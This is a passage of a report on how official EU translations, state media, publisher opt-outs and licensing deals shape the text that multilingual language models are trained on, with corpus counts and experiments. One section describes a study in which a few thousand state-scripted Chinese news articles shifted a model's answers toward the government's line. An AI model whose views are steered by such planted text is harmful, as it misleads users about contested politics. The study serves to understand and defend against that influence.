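Models' test scores in each language would be a better measure than amounts of text, but European benchmarks tend to cover the same languages as the models. The EuroLLM team tested its model only in the languages it supports, which exclude Basque, Welsh and Icelandic. DG Translation has released EU MMLU, a set of more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Professional translators and translation students translated them without starting from machine output. EU MMLU lists 16 official EU languages so far, and the department plans to add only the remaining official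 ones, Slator (2026) reports. Neither test includes Icelandic, so neither can show whether models do better in Maltese than in Icelandic because of Maltese's official EU status.

### How current European models use the text

The developers pretrained EuroLLM-22B on about 4 trillion tokens, including parallel text, in which each sentence appears with its translation. At least ten of the 37 sources of parallel text, including Europarl, the JRC-Acquis, DGT-TM and the UN Parallel Corpus, come from EU or UN institutions. The developers used translations into and out of English and discarded sentence pairs that scored poorly for translation quality. In the later phases, they added whole documents from Europarl.

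DG Translation relies much more heavily on institutional text. Its EU Institutional LLM, released in July 2026, is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, further pretrained on Euramis. The European Commission states that the project's data has at least 1 billion tokens for each low-resource language. That is more than Oepen and colleagues found for Maltese or Irish in any of their three web collections, though the two projects may count tokens differently. Slator reports that the model beat the original Mixtral in every language tested, on a benchmark made from EU institutional texts. A model trained on such texts ought to do well on that benchmark, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle everyday questions, such as a Maltese teenager asking about a breakup.

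Official status may influence developers more by guiding which languages they choose than by supplying translations. EuroLLM, the Institutional LLM and EU MMLU all start from the EU's 24 official languages. A planned open model with more than 400 billion parameters does too, and the Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026). OpenEuroLLM lists 36 languages, adding Catalan, Basque, Galician, Icelandic and others but not Welsh. Irish and Maltese are the only languages on that list with less than a billion tokens in every web collection. A developer choosing languages by the amount of text would drop these two first, but they are included because they are official EU languages.

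Iceland and Wales have to find other ways onto such lists, which may be one reason both governments have made arrangements with AI companies.

### What official text leaves out

EU law is an unrepresentative sample of a language. The most common subject headings in the JRC-Acquis include imports, tariff quotas, health certificates and veterinary inspection. Numbers make up 6.5% of its tokens, and about half the documents have annexes, some of which are lists of goods or addresses. The translators' work as a whole is only somewhat more varied, since law-making accounted for 56% of it in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025). A model can learn Maltese grammar very well from this text and still lack the everyday vocabulary people use at home.

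Because each law has the same content in every language, the corpora can teach a model to translate but not how Finns and Maltese people differ. Most of the text in the smaller languages is translated, since 72% of the documents in 2008 began in English and 11% in French. Training on pairs of Maltese and English sentences might also make a model's Maltese answers more like its English ones, although an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

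The Commission describes the Euramis data as "aligned with core European values". That is plausible if it means the values in EU treaties and legislation, on which the institutions have agreed official positions. But a benchmark of institutional texts can't measure whether the model's answers match what Maltese or Latvian people think. Post-training may also outweigh any values in the official text. For EuroLLM-22B, English made up 60% of the post-training data, and the developers generated many of the sample answers with other open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

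Parliamentary debate is livelier than legislation because members argue about what their voters want. But in a corpus of 21 languages, most of the Estonian text must be translations of what other countries' politicians said. Irish and Maltese have a further disadvantage. Members of the European Parliament voted 303 to 200 to let the Parliament operate without full interpretation for the two languages until July 2029, according to The Journal's *Irish EU Presidency is opportunity to address lack of Irish interpreters*. Cynthia Ní Mhurchú, an Irish member, can use Irish in the plenary sessions held in Strasbourg one week a month, where interpreters cover one-minute speeches. She feels the shortage of interpreters most in the committees, where members go through legislation in detail. The EU now translates its new laws into Irish, but Irish speakers who want to debate them in committee usually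 have to use English.

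## What is in training corpora: counts by language, country and source

How much the text from a data-sharing deal matters, such as the EU's translations, depends on what developers already have. Several large training corpora are public, so researchers can count their contents. These counts cover the first link, access, and part of the second, inclusion.

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that publishes a free copy of a large sample of the web about once a month. Other groups then filter out spam and duplicates. FineWeb, an English corpus made this way, has more than 15 trillion tokens. Its companion FineWeb-2 has over 3 trillion words in other languages. CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, has 6.3 trillion tokens.

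### Languages and their speakers

English accounted for 40.6% of the pages Common Crawl collected in July 2026, Turkish for 1.35%, Persian for 0.70% and Arabic for 0.65%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). A language with longer-than-average pages would have a larger share of the tokens than of the pages.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares languages' shares of pages with their shares of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. English therefore has about 13 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic.

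The gaps are wider among smaller languages. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of the pages, about the same as Khmer, the language of Cambodia. *M-GATE* (2026), which ranks languages for a benchmark, attributes Tagalog's low share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Icelandic, with about 400,000 speakers, had 0.04% in September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

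FineWeb-2 has a similar pattern after filtering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* lists FineWeb-2 page counts for 114 languages, about 5.0 billion pages in total. Russian has 14% of them, Chinese 13%, German 10%, Spanish 9% and Japanese 8%. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers but only 0.4% of the pages, a smaller share than Slovak, which has about five million speakers. Icelandic has more pages than Swahili, Hausa and Amharic combined.

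A data-sharing deal could add more text in some of these languages than in others. A lot of Hindi and Hausa may be out of reach of web crawlers, in print or in broadcasts that could be transcribed. There may be less Tagalog to share if Filipinos do most of their public writing in English.

Some ways of adding text are easier than negotiating a deal. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for the addresses of websites in languages other than English. By September 2025, contributions from 67 people had added more than 4,700 addresses to the crawler's starting list. This requires no government approval, but it only helps with text that is already online and open to crawlers.

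The software that labels pages by language also limits these counts. Common Crawl's tool recognises 160 languages, but not Acehnese, Buginese or Sardinian, so the published shares include no figures for them. Common Crawl and its partners released a test set in 109 languages to measure how often such tools mislabel real web pages (Common Crawl, *CommonLID*, 2026).

The number of languages in a collection of datasets can overstate how well those languages are covered. Text datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, are labelled with 7,934 languages in total. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that 96% of those languages appear only in multilingual datasets, and usually in just a few. English-only datasets make up 57% of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English add another 30%.

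It is also getting harder to assume that a person wrote a given web page. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of Common Crawl pages that contain text AI wrote or edited. That share was 2.2 percentage points lower for bilingual pages than for English-only pages in February 2023, and 12.7 points lower in August 2026. The estimates for languages other than English are less certain because the researchers calibrated their detector for only some of those languages, using AI systems from around 2023. Newspaper archives that end before 2022 contain little AI-written text, which may make them more valuable to developers than one would expect from their word counts.

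### Countries

A page's country is harder to identify than its language. The usual clue is the ending of the web address, such as .no for Norway. In Common Crawl's statistics for March 2025, 42.4% of addresses had a country ending and 55.4% had a generic one such as .com, which sites in any country can use. Common Crawl publishes counts by continent but notes that it can't assign .com or .net to any region. Counts by country ending therefore miss more than half of the crawl, and they probably understate the United States the most, since few American sites use .us.

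Counts by language can hide differences between countries that share a language. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) investigates a bias towards American English at several stages of model development, and its audit includes six pretraining corpora. A corpus could be almost entirely in English and still represent Ghana or Australia poorly. A deal for either country's newspapers would not visibly change the count by language, even if it greatly increased the amount of text about that country.

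### State media's share of the web

A text's source is sometimes easier to establish than its country, because researchers can list the websites of known organisations. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* does this for state media, using State Media Monitor, a database of outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. This broad definition covers the BBC as well as Russia's RT.

The researchers had a language model suggest web addresses for each outlet, then checked them by hand and searched for replacements where necessary. This gave them 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. They extracted every page in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 whose domain matched one of the addresses, and kept only countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000 pages of any kind. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

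Many of those articles are repeats. FineWeb is deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article collected in ten crawls can appear ten times. Keeping one copy of each page cuts the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the rest only from 39 million to 37 million. The total with repeats is the better guide to training, since a model trained on the whole corpus would process every copy.

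State Media Monitor also rates how much control a government has over each outlet. The researchers reduced its seven ratings to two, "controlled" and "independent". The last column of the table uses the "controlled" rating.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
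| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Russia and China also publish a great deal in their own languages, but the state's share stays low because so much other text exists in Russian and Chinese. In a language with little text, a few outlets can supply a large share. The 17.8% for Uyghur is only about 30,000 pages.

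A high share isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. All the state-media pages in Māori and in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards, come from independent outlets. A language's state media can also belong to a country other than the one where most of its speakers live. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but 97% of its state-media pages come from independent outlets, which are probably mostly foreign services such as the BBC's.

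The "controlled" label can also cover outlets of governments that disagree with each other. The database gives it to the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur service has reported critically on Beijing for years. The remaining Uyghur state-media pages, about 41%, come from outlets with no label. The table therefore can't show which government's account of Xinjiang a model would learn from Uyghur text.

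Counts of English-language state media pages show which countries make an effort to reach foreigners. The United States has the most, with 15.7 million, and Russia is second with 8.3 million, ahead of Australia and the United Kingdom. Countries whose state media are mainly radio and television, such as India, have few or none. A government can therefore get its content into English training data by publishing free articles in English, without negotiating with a developer. The researchers also found that models shift towards a country's territorial claims when they look up its state media while answering, although this effect does not come from training.

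### Publishers that opt out

Controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, with two abrupt jumps. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages fell far less. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* attributes the second jump to publishers opting out of web crawling, which they can do by posting instructions not to crawl their sites.

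The 93% is mostly due to the near-disappearance of independent broadcasters such as the BBC, not to a large rise in propaganda. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by each group's share of state media shows that controlled outlets rose only slightly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell by more than nine-tenths, from about 0.22% to 0.013%.

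That fits the opt-out explanation, but the researchers inferred that explanation from the page counts. They acknowledge that changes in which sites Common Crawl visits could also have contributed. Checking each broadcaster's instructions to crawlers, month by month, would be a more direct test.

The labels are another weakness, because the researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year. State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled in 2025, and the agency's pages make up about 9 million of the 79 million English pages. Under the earlier rating, every American page in the dataset would count as independent. With the 2022 ratings for all outlets, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%.

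Opt-outs change which text counts as new in a data-sharing deal. A developer has little reason to pay for articles that anyone can crawl. Once a publisher blocks crawlers, a licence may be the only lawful way to get its later articles, so a deal makes much more difference to what the developer can access. State outlets have less need to sell, since their governments usually want as many readers as possible. If independent publishers opt out and then fail to reach agreements, state-controlled outlets will supply a growing share of the news that developers can still get for free.

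### State text on other people's websites

Counting by domain misses text that one site copies from another. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched instead for the wording of Chinese state-coordinated media, news text that the government scripts or curates. In the first of their six studies, they audited the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX.

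The researchers compared the corpus with two collections. One contained about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences, measured how similar the two sets of sequences were on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match.

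That threshold sounds low, so they had two research assistants judge a sample of pairs. Among the weakest matches, those scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought 86% involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other thought 95% did. Most matched documents share only some passages with the state text, and few are complete reprints.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24.0% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at around the overall rate. A model trained on this corpus would therefore learn about the Communist Party's Central Committee from text with a much higher share of the state's wording than 1.64%.

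Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The ten domains with the most matches include government and party sites, but also a site for reading novels and the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet, and that this explains more of the matches than direct crawling of official outlets does. Their list of 3,383 news sites is incomplete, so the true share could be higher.

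WorldStateMedia's 0.2% for Chinese is therefore probably far too low as a measure of state influence on the text, though it may be a fair count of pages on state outlets' own sites. It isn't directly comparable with the CulturaX figure, because the two come from different corpora and cover different kinds of state text. But a search limited to known domains would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the matches in CulturaX.

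Copying also affects licensed text. If a national newspaper signs an exclusive licence with one developer, other developers may still train on passages that bloggers and aggregators have copied. The licence would matter most for articles that few people had reproduced, such as local news or articles archived from before the web.

### One archive against several corpora

The size of a deal means little without a corpus to compare it with. For example, the Norwegian experiment described in the next section used about 9.0 billion words from Norwegian newspapers, or 12.6 billion tokens at 1.4 tokens per word.

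The next table divides this quantity by the size of four corpora. The size of the Norwegian part of FineWeb-2, about 24 billion words, is a rough estimate based on its 39 million pages and the FineWeb-2 average of about 600 words a page.

| Corpus for comparison | Size | Newspapers as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian part of FineWeb-2 | about 24 billion words | about 38% |
| Norwegian-centred corpus | 40.1 billion words | 22% |
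| All of FineWeb-2 | over 3 trillion words | 0.3% |
| English FineWeb | over 15 trillion tokens | 0.08% |

The newspaper text is more than a fifth the size of a corpus built for Norwegian, and less than a thousandth the size of a large English one. A deal with a national library that is training its own model might therefore change that model a lot, while the same deal with an American company could add very little to its corpus. The estimate for FineWeb-2 also assumes that it contains none of the newspaper text, but it surely contains some, since newspapers put many articles online for free.

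Raising 0.08% to the equivalent of 22% through a higher sampling weight would require training the model on the newspapers more than 300 times for each pass over the rest of the corpus. A developer would be very unlikely to do that for a general model, but could get a similar result by continuing pretraining on mostly Norwegian text.

For the smallest languages, a single archive can contain more text than the entire web. All the Uyghur in FineWeb-2 comes to about 100 million words, assuming 600 words a page. A daily newspaper that prints 50,000 words an issue would produce that much in five and a half years. A Chinese state newspaper is the most likely owner of such an archive in Uyghur, so a deal that doubled the language's text might well make a model more fluent in Uyghur while moving its answers on politics closer to the official line. For Māori, which has about as many pages, the likely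 partners would be independent broadcasters or Māori organisations, and the same amount of text could have a very different influence.

### Undisclosed corpora and unmeasured effects

All these counts come from open corpora. The companies behind the most popular chatbots rarely publish what they train on. They may use Common Crawl, but they filter it in their own ways and add books, licensed text and AI-generated text.

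Researchers can estimate the mixture indirectly. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) has models generate text at random and uses the mix of languages in the output to estimate the mix in the training data. The researchers compared the result with the published language mix of Llama 2, an older Meta model and one of the few with such figures. The method requires a model that anyone can download, and post-training might alter which languages the model tends to produce. The method would also be far too coarse to show whether a company had used a particular newspaper archive, especially one that made up 0.08% of the tokens.

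Counting the text in a corpus doesn't establish what a model learned from it, even when the corpus is open. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) come closest to connecting the two in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They randomly sampled documents from the mostly English corpora behind three open models and used language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the pretraining data, about 5% of documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. A corpus can therefore be lopsided within a single language, which a table of language shares would not show.

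The researchers also compared the positions documents took on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare, with those the models took, and found a correlation of 0.88. But the three corpora were politically very similar, even though the researchers had chosen them to overlap as little as possible. Comparing the finished models therefore can't isolate the effect of political text from everything else the models have in common.

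## Experiments that change the data and measure the answers

Researchers can isolate a text's effect on a model with an experiment that changes only that text, but not by counting what a corpus contains. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most train a finished model further on added text and compare the result with the original model.

Two experiments matter most for data-sharing deals. A Norwegian team used books and newspapers controlled by publishers, the kind of text that deals supply, but tested only how well the models performed. An American team tested models' political opinions, using Chinese newspaper articles, some of which the government had scripted.

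### Norwegian books and newspapers

In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rightsholders told the government they wanted compensation if developers trained language models on their works. The Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to find out how much difference the works made to the models. Before the Norwegian newspaper agreement, the library and two universities tested this in an experiment called Mímir. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

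The library already had digital copies of almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, because publishers must deposit their works there. Where the scans were poor or the articles were behind a paywall, the team made agreements with the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the newspaper groups Amedia and Schibsted.

The team built two corpora. The "base" corpus has 40.1 billion words of web text, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers that were already free to use. The "extended" corpus has 82.1 billion words and adds about 18 billion from publisher-controlled books and 9 billion from publisher-controlled newspapers. On each corpus, the team trained one model from scratch and another starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. It also made nine specialised models by continuing to train the base model on a single type of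 text, such as fiction or newspapers, and post-trained the four main models on nearly 5,000 Norwegian instructions. This produced 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and took 270,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single specialised processor.

The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks and grouped the scores into nine skills, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the models trained from scratch, before post-training.

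| Skill | Base | Extended | Base + newspapers | Base + nonfiction books | Base + fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
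| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 47.6 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 41.0 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| Total | 414.0 | 441.8 | 440.4 | 427.4 | 408.2 |

The extended corpus raised the total score by 6.7%, and the newspapers alone, nine billion words, raised it by 6.4%. The newspapers' gain was concentrated in Norwegian language and translation, which together rose by 31 points. Four other skills got worse, and the net gain was 26 points. The Norwegian language tests cover comma placement, grammatical corrections and idioms, which a model could plausibly learn from professionally edited newspapers. World knowledge scores barely changed, although those tests include quiz questions from NRK.

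Fiction lowered the total by 1.4%. Translated books lowered it by 1.1%, while books originally written in Norwegian raised it by 3.4%. Many of the translated books may be novels, so the two losses could have the same cause. But fiction made the model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they need better tests of what fiction contributes, such as tests of creative writing or plot comprehension.

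The base and extended models differ in more than publisher-controlled text. The team kept the proportions of languages constant, so when it added Norwegian books and newspapers it also added more English, Swedish, Danish and code. About a third of the extra text in the extended corpus is not publisher-controlled. The specialised models avoid that problem, but each trained for 10,000 steps more than the base model, so some of their gains could come from the extra training. The extra training can't explain why newspapers helped and fiction hurt, since all nine models had the same number of extra steps.

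None of the 28 tasks tested whether a model shares the values of Norwegians. The closest was a fairness test, which checks whether a model favours or discriminates against groups defined by race, religion, gender and similar attributes. The published score combines it with a test of common misconceptions, so the drop from 53.5 to 48.0 after adding newspapers could mean more prejudice, more false beliefs or both. Even a separate fairness score wouldn't show whether the model's views on religion or child-rearing had come closer to those of people in Norway. Novels might well affect such views more than news does, but these tests would not detect the difference.

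The publishers' text made much less difference when training started from Mistral 7B. The extended version then beat the base version by only 0.6%, and the team was unsure whether that difference was statistically significant. de la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already learned from so much text that adding more brought diminishing returns, or its undisclosed training data already included similar Norwegian material. Either would make it harder for a library to improve a large company's model, since such a model has usually seen far more text than Mistral 7B had. In the terms used earlier, the first explanation is a weak effect and the second is a failure of access.

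After seeing the results, some rightsholders disputed whether older permissions covered this use, so the team removed about 1 billion words of newspapers from the base corpus and trained new models for public release. With this smaller change, the new models performed about as well as the originals. The removed text was about 2.5% of the corpus, a far larger share than a national newspaper archive would have in an American company's training data at normal weight.

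### Chinese news with and without a government script

Changing a model's opinions might take much less text than changing its skills. In the third of their six studies, Waight and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 13B, whose training data had included very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents and saved a copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They then briefly post-trained every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English, so that it could answer questions.

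The researchers ran this procedure separately with three sets of documents:

- scripted news, which newspapers printed on the central government's instructions
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press
- random Chinese web pages, excluding any that shared much wording with state-coordinated media

The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received the post-training but not the extra documents, and judged which was more favourable to China. If the extra documents had no effect, each copy's answers should be judged more favourable about half the time.

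The model retrained on only 6,400 scripted documents gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and web pages also pushed the answers in the government's favour, but less strongly. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages said it is. The model trained on unscripted news denied it and described the system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

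With three sets of documents, the researchers can separate the effects of the Chinese language, political subject matter and government authorship. Comparing only the scripted-news model with the original Llama 2 would mix these effects. The web pages are also in Chinese, but they differ from scripted news in subject and style. The unscripted articles are much more similar, since they are also Chinese newspaper articles and the researchers matched them to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The main remaining difference is whether the government supplied the text.

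The researchers matched scripted and unscripted articles only approximately. They started with about a million articles from 46 newspapers. An earlier study had classified 5.6% of these articles as scripted. They sorted the articles into broad topics, such as local politics or business and finance, and paired scripted with unscripted articles from the same year and of similar length. They dropped the 12.7% of scripted articles that had no match, which left 41,517 articles in each set. Two articles on local politics could still cover different events, and a scripted report on a party meeting may praise the party more partly because it covers a party meeting. Differences in subject therefore probably explain some of the gap between scripted and unscripted news. The gap also understates the overall influence of state control, because the state also controls the newspapers that published the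 unscripted articles.

The team also asked about Germany, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States and found much weaker effects, so the additional training did not simply make the model more positive about everything. The "almost 80%" is how often the answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. When GPT-4o judged each answer without seeing the original model's answer beside it, scripted news still had the largest effect.

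Answers in other languages changed too. Of the languages tested, traditional Chinese changed most, then Japanese, then Korean. They rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less than Chinese ones. A deal for one country's newspapers could therefore affect people who have no part in it. For example, Norwegian and Danish share much of their vocabulary, so a large Norwegian archive might change a model's answers in Danish, although this experiment didn't test those languages.

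The amount of text was tiny. The model processed at most 512 tokens at a time, so 6,400 documents come to no more than 3.3 million tokens. At two tokens per word, the Estonian collection offered to Meta would be over 2,000 times larger, but it wouldn't necessarily have a bigger effect. In the experiment, the state news came at the end of the raw-text stage with nothing else mixed in, and text used late in training tends to influence models more. A developer would normally mix a donation into trillions of other tokens.

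Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They do not know how closely it resembles the way companies train commercial models. To save computing power, they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added numbers instead of changing all of a model's parameters. They got similar results when they cut the capacity of those additions to a half and then a quarter, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one version of Llama, but both models are small by current standards.

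This is still the strongest evidence that who wrote a text can affect a model's opinions, beyond the effect of the language it is in. It is a reason to worry about a deal with a state publisher. It doesn't show that the model moved closer to the views of the Chinese population, because the researchers measured support for the government and didn't compare the answers with survey responses. It also doesn't show that an independent newspaper archive would have an equally strong effect. Scripted articles repeat the same official phrases, and the researchers think this consistency makes the material easier for a model to learn. A newspaper whose columnists disagree with each other might shift a model's opinions less, or in several directions.

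### News that a model reads while answering

A developer can also use a publisher's articles without training on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. If a deal gives a chatbot this kind of access to a newspaper archive, the articles can change its answers immediately, and removing them from the collection ends their influence.

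*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tests this method on territorial disputes, using the state-media articles described in the previous section. The researchers asked four models to choose which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked about each territory in several languages, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for Crimea, for a total of 720 questions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, all well behind current ones.

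The researchers varied which articles the model could read. In one condition, it received only articles retrieved from Russian outlets for a question in Russian, and only articles from Ukrainian outlets for a question in Ukrainian. In the other, it received articles retrieved from a pool of all claimants' articles for every question. They ran both conditions with the countries' English-language state media, which are aimed mostly at foreigners, and with their media in other languages.

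Each model's answers varied more between languages when it read only one claimant's articles than when it read the pooled collection. They varied most when the articles were in English. The study's main measure of bias compares how well answers in the controlling country's language and answers in the other claimants' languages agree with Wikipedia. For Llama and Command-R, the relative gap between the two levels of agreement exceeded 100% when the articles retrieved for each question were one country's English articles. The researchers couldn't tell whether state media write more one-sidedly for foreigners or whether English text sways models more easily.

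Pooling the articles made the answers more consistent but not more accurate. Accuracy here means that a model's English answer agrees with Wikipedia, a debatable standard for a disputed border. Across 16 combinations of model and state-media collection, retrieval lowered this score in eight and raised it in two, and the pooled collections did worst. Retrieving Wikipedia articles instead raised the score in seven of eight cases, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because Wikipedia also supplies the reference answers.

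The experiment suggests a risk in signing with only one side of a dispute, because a chatbot that can search only one country's archive resembles the models that read one claimant's articles. Agreements with publishers on both sides would bring it closer to the models that read the pooled articles. How much this matters for the models people use today is uncertain, because newer models may be better at noticing that a source has an interest in the answer.

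### The case for post-training

Some researchers argue that a model gets its values mostly from post-training. If so, a newspaper archive donated as raw text might have little effect on those values.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through two steps of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, a Chinese family of models, and tested copies saved during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. They adapted the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

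Fine-tuning changed the answers early and sometimes by a lot. The researchers trained the smaller Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. In another copy, trained on a set of machine-written tasks and answers called Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while support for immigration rose by 0.15. Since both copies began as the same pretrained model, the difference must come from the fine-tuning data.

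WildChat probably made the model more neutral because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides. A developer that fine-tunes a model on another chatbot's answers can give it that chatbot's habits. If newspapers in a pretraining corpus made a model more sympathetic to one side of a debate, such fine-tuning could then hide the change by making its answers neutral.

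Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation usually does little to change the values set by fine-tuning. They attribute this to standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to express similar values, so training on them does little to favour one position. When they built a dataset whose paired answers clearly differed in values, preference optimisation did change the model's positions, by amounts that depended on the algorithm. Even with a standard dataset, the SimPO algorithm raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27, while DPO raised it by 0.01.

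The study leaves out pretraining, as its researchers point out. It can show that fine-tuning changes a model's expressed values, but not that fine-tuning matters more than the raw text used in pretraining. Ranking the two stages would require an experiment that changes both.

Ceron and colleagues offer some evidence that pretraining is important. They could follow only one of their three model families, OLMo 3, from raw text to finished chatbot, because its developers publish the data for each stage. On eight policy issues, its positions leaned in the same direction before post-training as after it, and post-training mostly made them stronger. The share of political text in the post-training data was less than half that in the pretraining data, but the political text was more lopsided. In the supervised fine-tuning data, left-leaning documents were 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

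The model's positions already matched the data's closely after pretraining, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. The correlation was 0.96 after fine-tuning, but with only eight issues the margins of error overlap heavily. These results fit the view that pretraining sets which way a model leans and post-training makes it lean further. But because the data leaned the same way at both stages, the study can't show what would happen if it leaned different ways, as it might if a San Francisco company fine-tuned a model whose pretraining data included a conservative country's newspapers.

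### The same data in different models

Fine-tuning on text from a particular culture also has less predictable effects than one might expect. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, fine-tuned three models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families on 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets. The datasets included Al Jazeera articles, Japanese literature, exam questions and social media posts. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and used the same settings. The researchers then tested the models' cultural knowledge, values and norms, partly with questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey.

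They tested whether a developer could predict a dataset's usefulness from its text alone. They measured properties such as the variety of its vocabulary and how similar its sentences were in meaning, and combined these into three summary scores for each dataset. Some scores correlated strongly with the test results. For Llama, one had a correlation of 0.85 with results on a test of Arabic cultural knowledge. But no score predicted results well for every language, model and test, and with so few datasets, some strong correlations could easily arise by chance.

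In a controlled follow-up test, the researchers trained separate models on three selections from each of five datasets per language: examples that ranked high on a score, examples that ranked low, and a random selection of the same size. Each selection usually had about 2,000 examples for Arabic and Japanese. For Arabic, examples that ranked high on the third score beat the random selection in nine of fifteen comparisons, and examples that ranked low beat it in eight. Because both groups won more often than they lost, having more of the property this score measures can't simply be better.

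CIDAR is a set of Arabic instructions designed to be culturally relevant. The same low-ranked selection from it improved DeepSeek's results by 0.117 of the range of scores on average and worsened Llama's by 0.112. A ministry that gave two developers identical files could therefore improve one model and worsen the other, which is a particular problem for deals based on the quality of a corpus.

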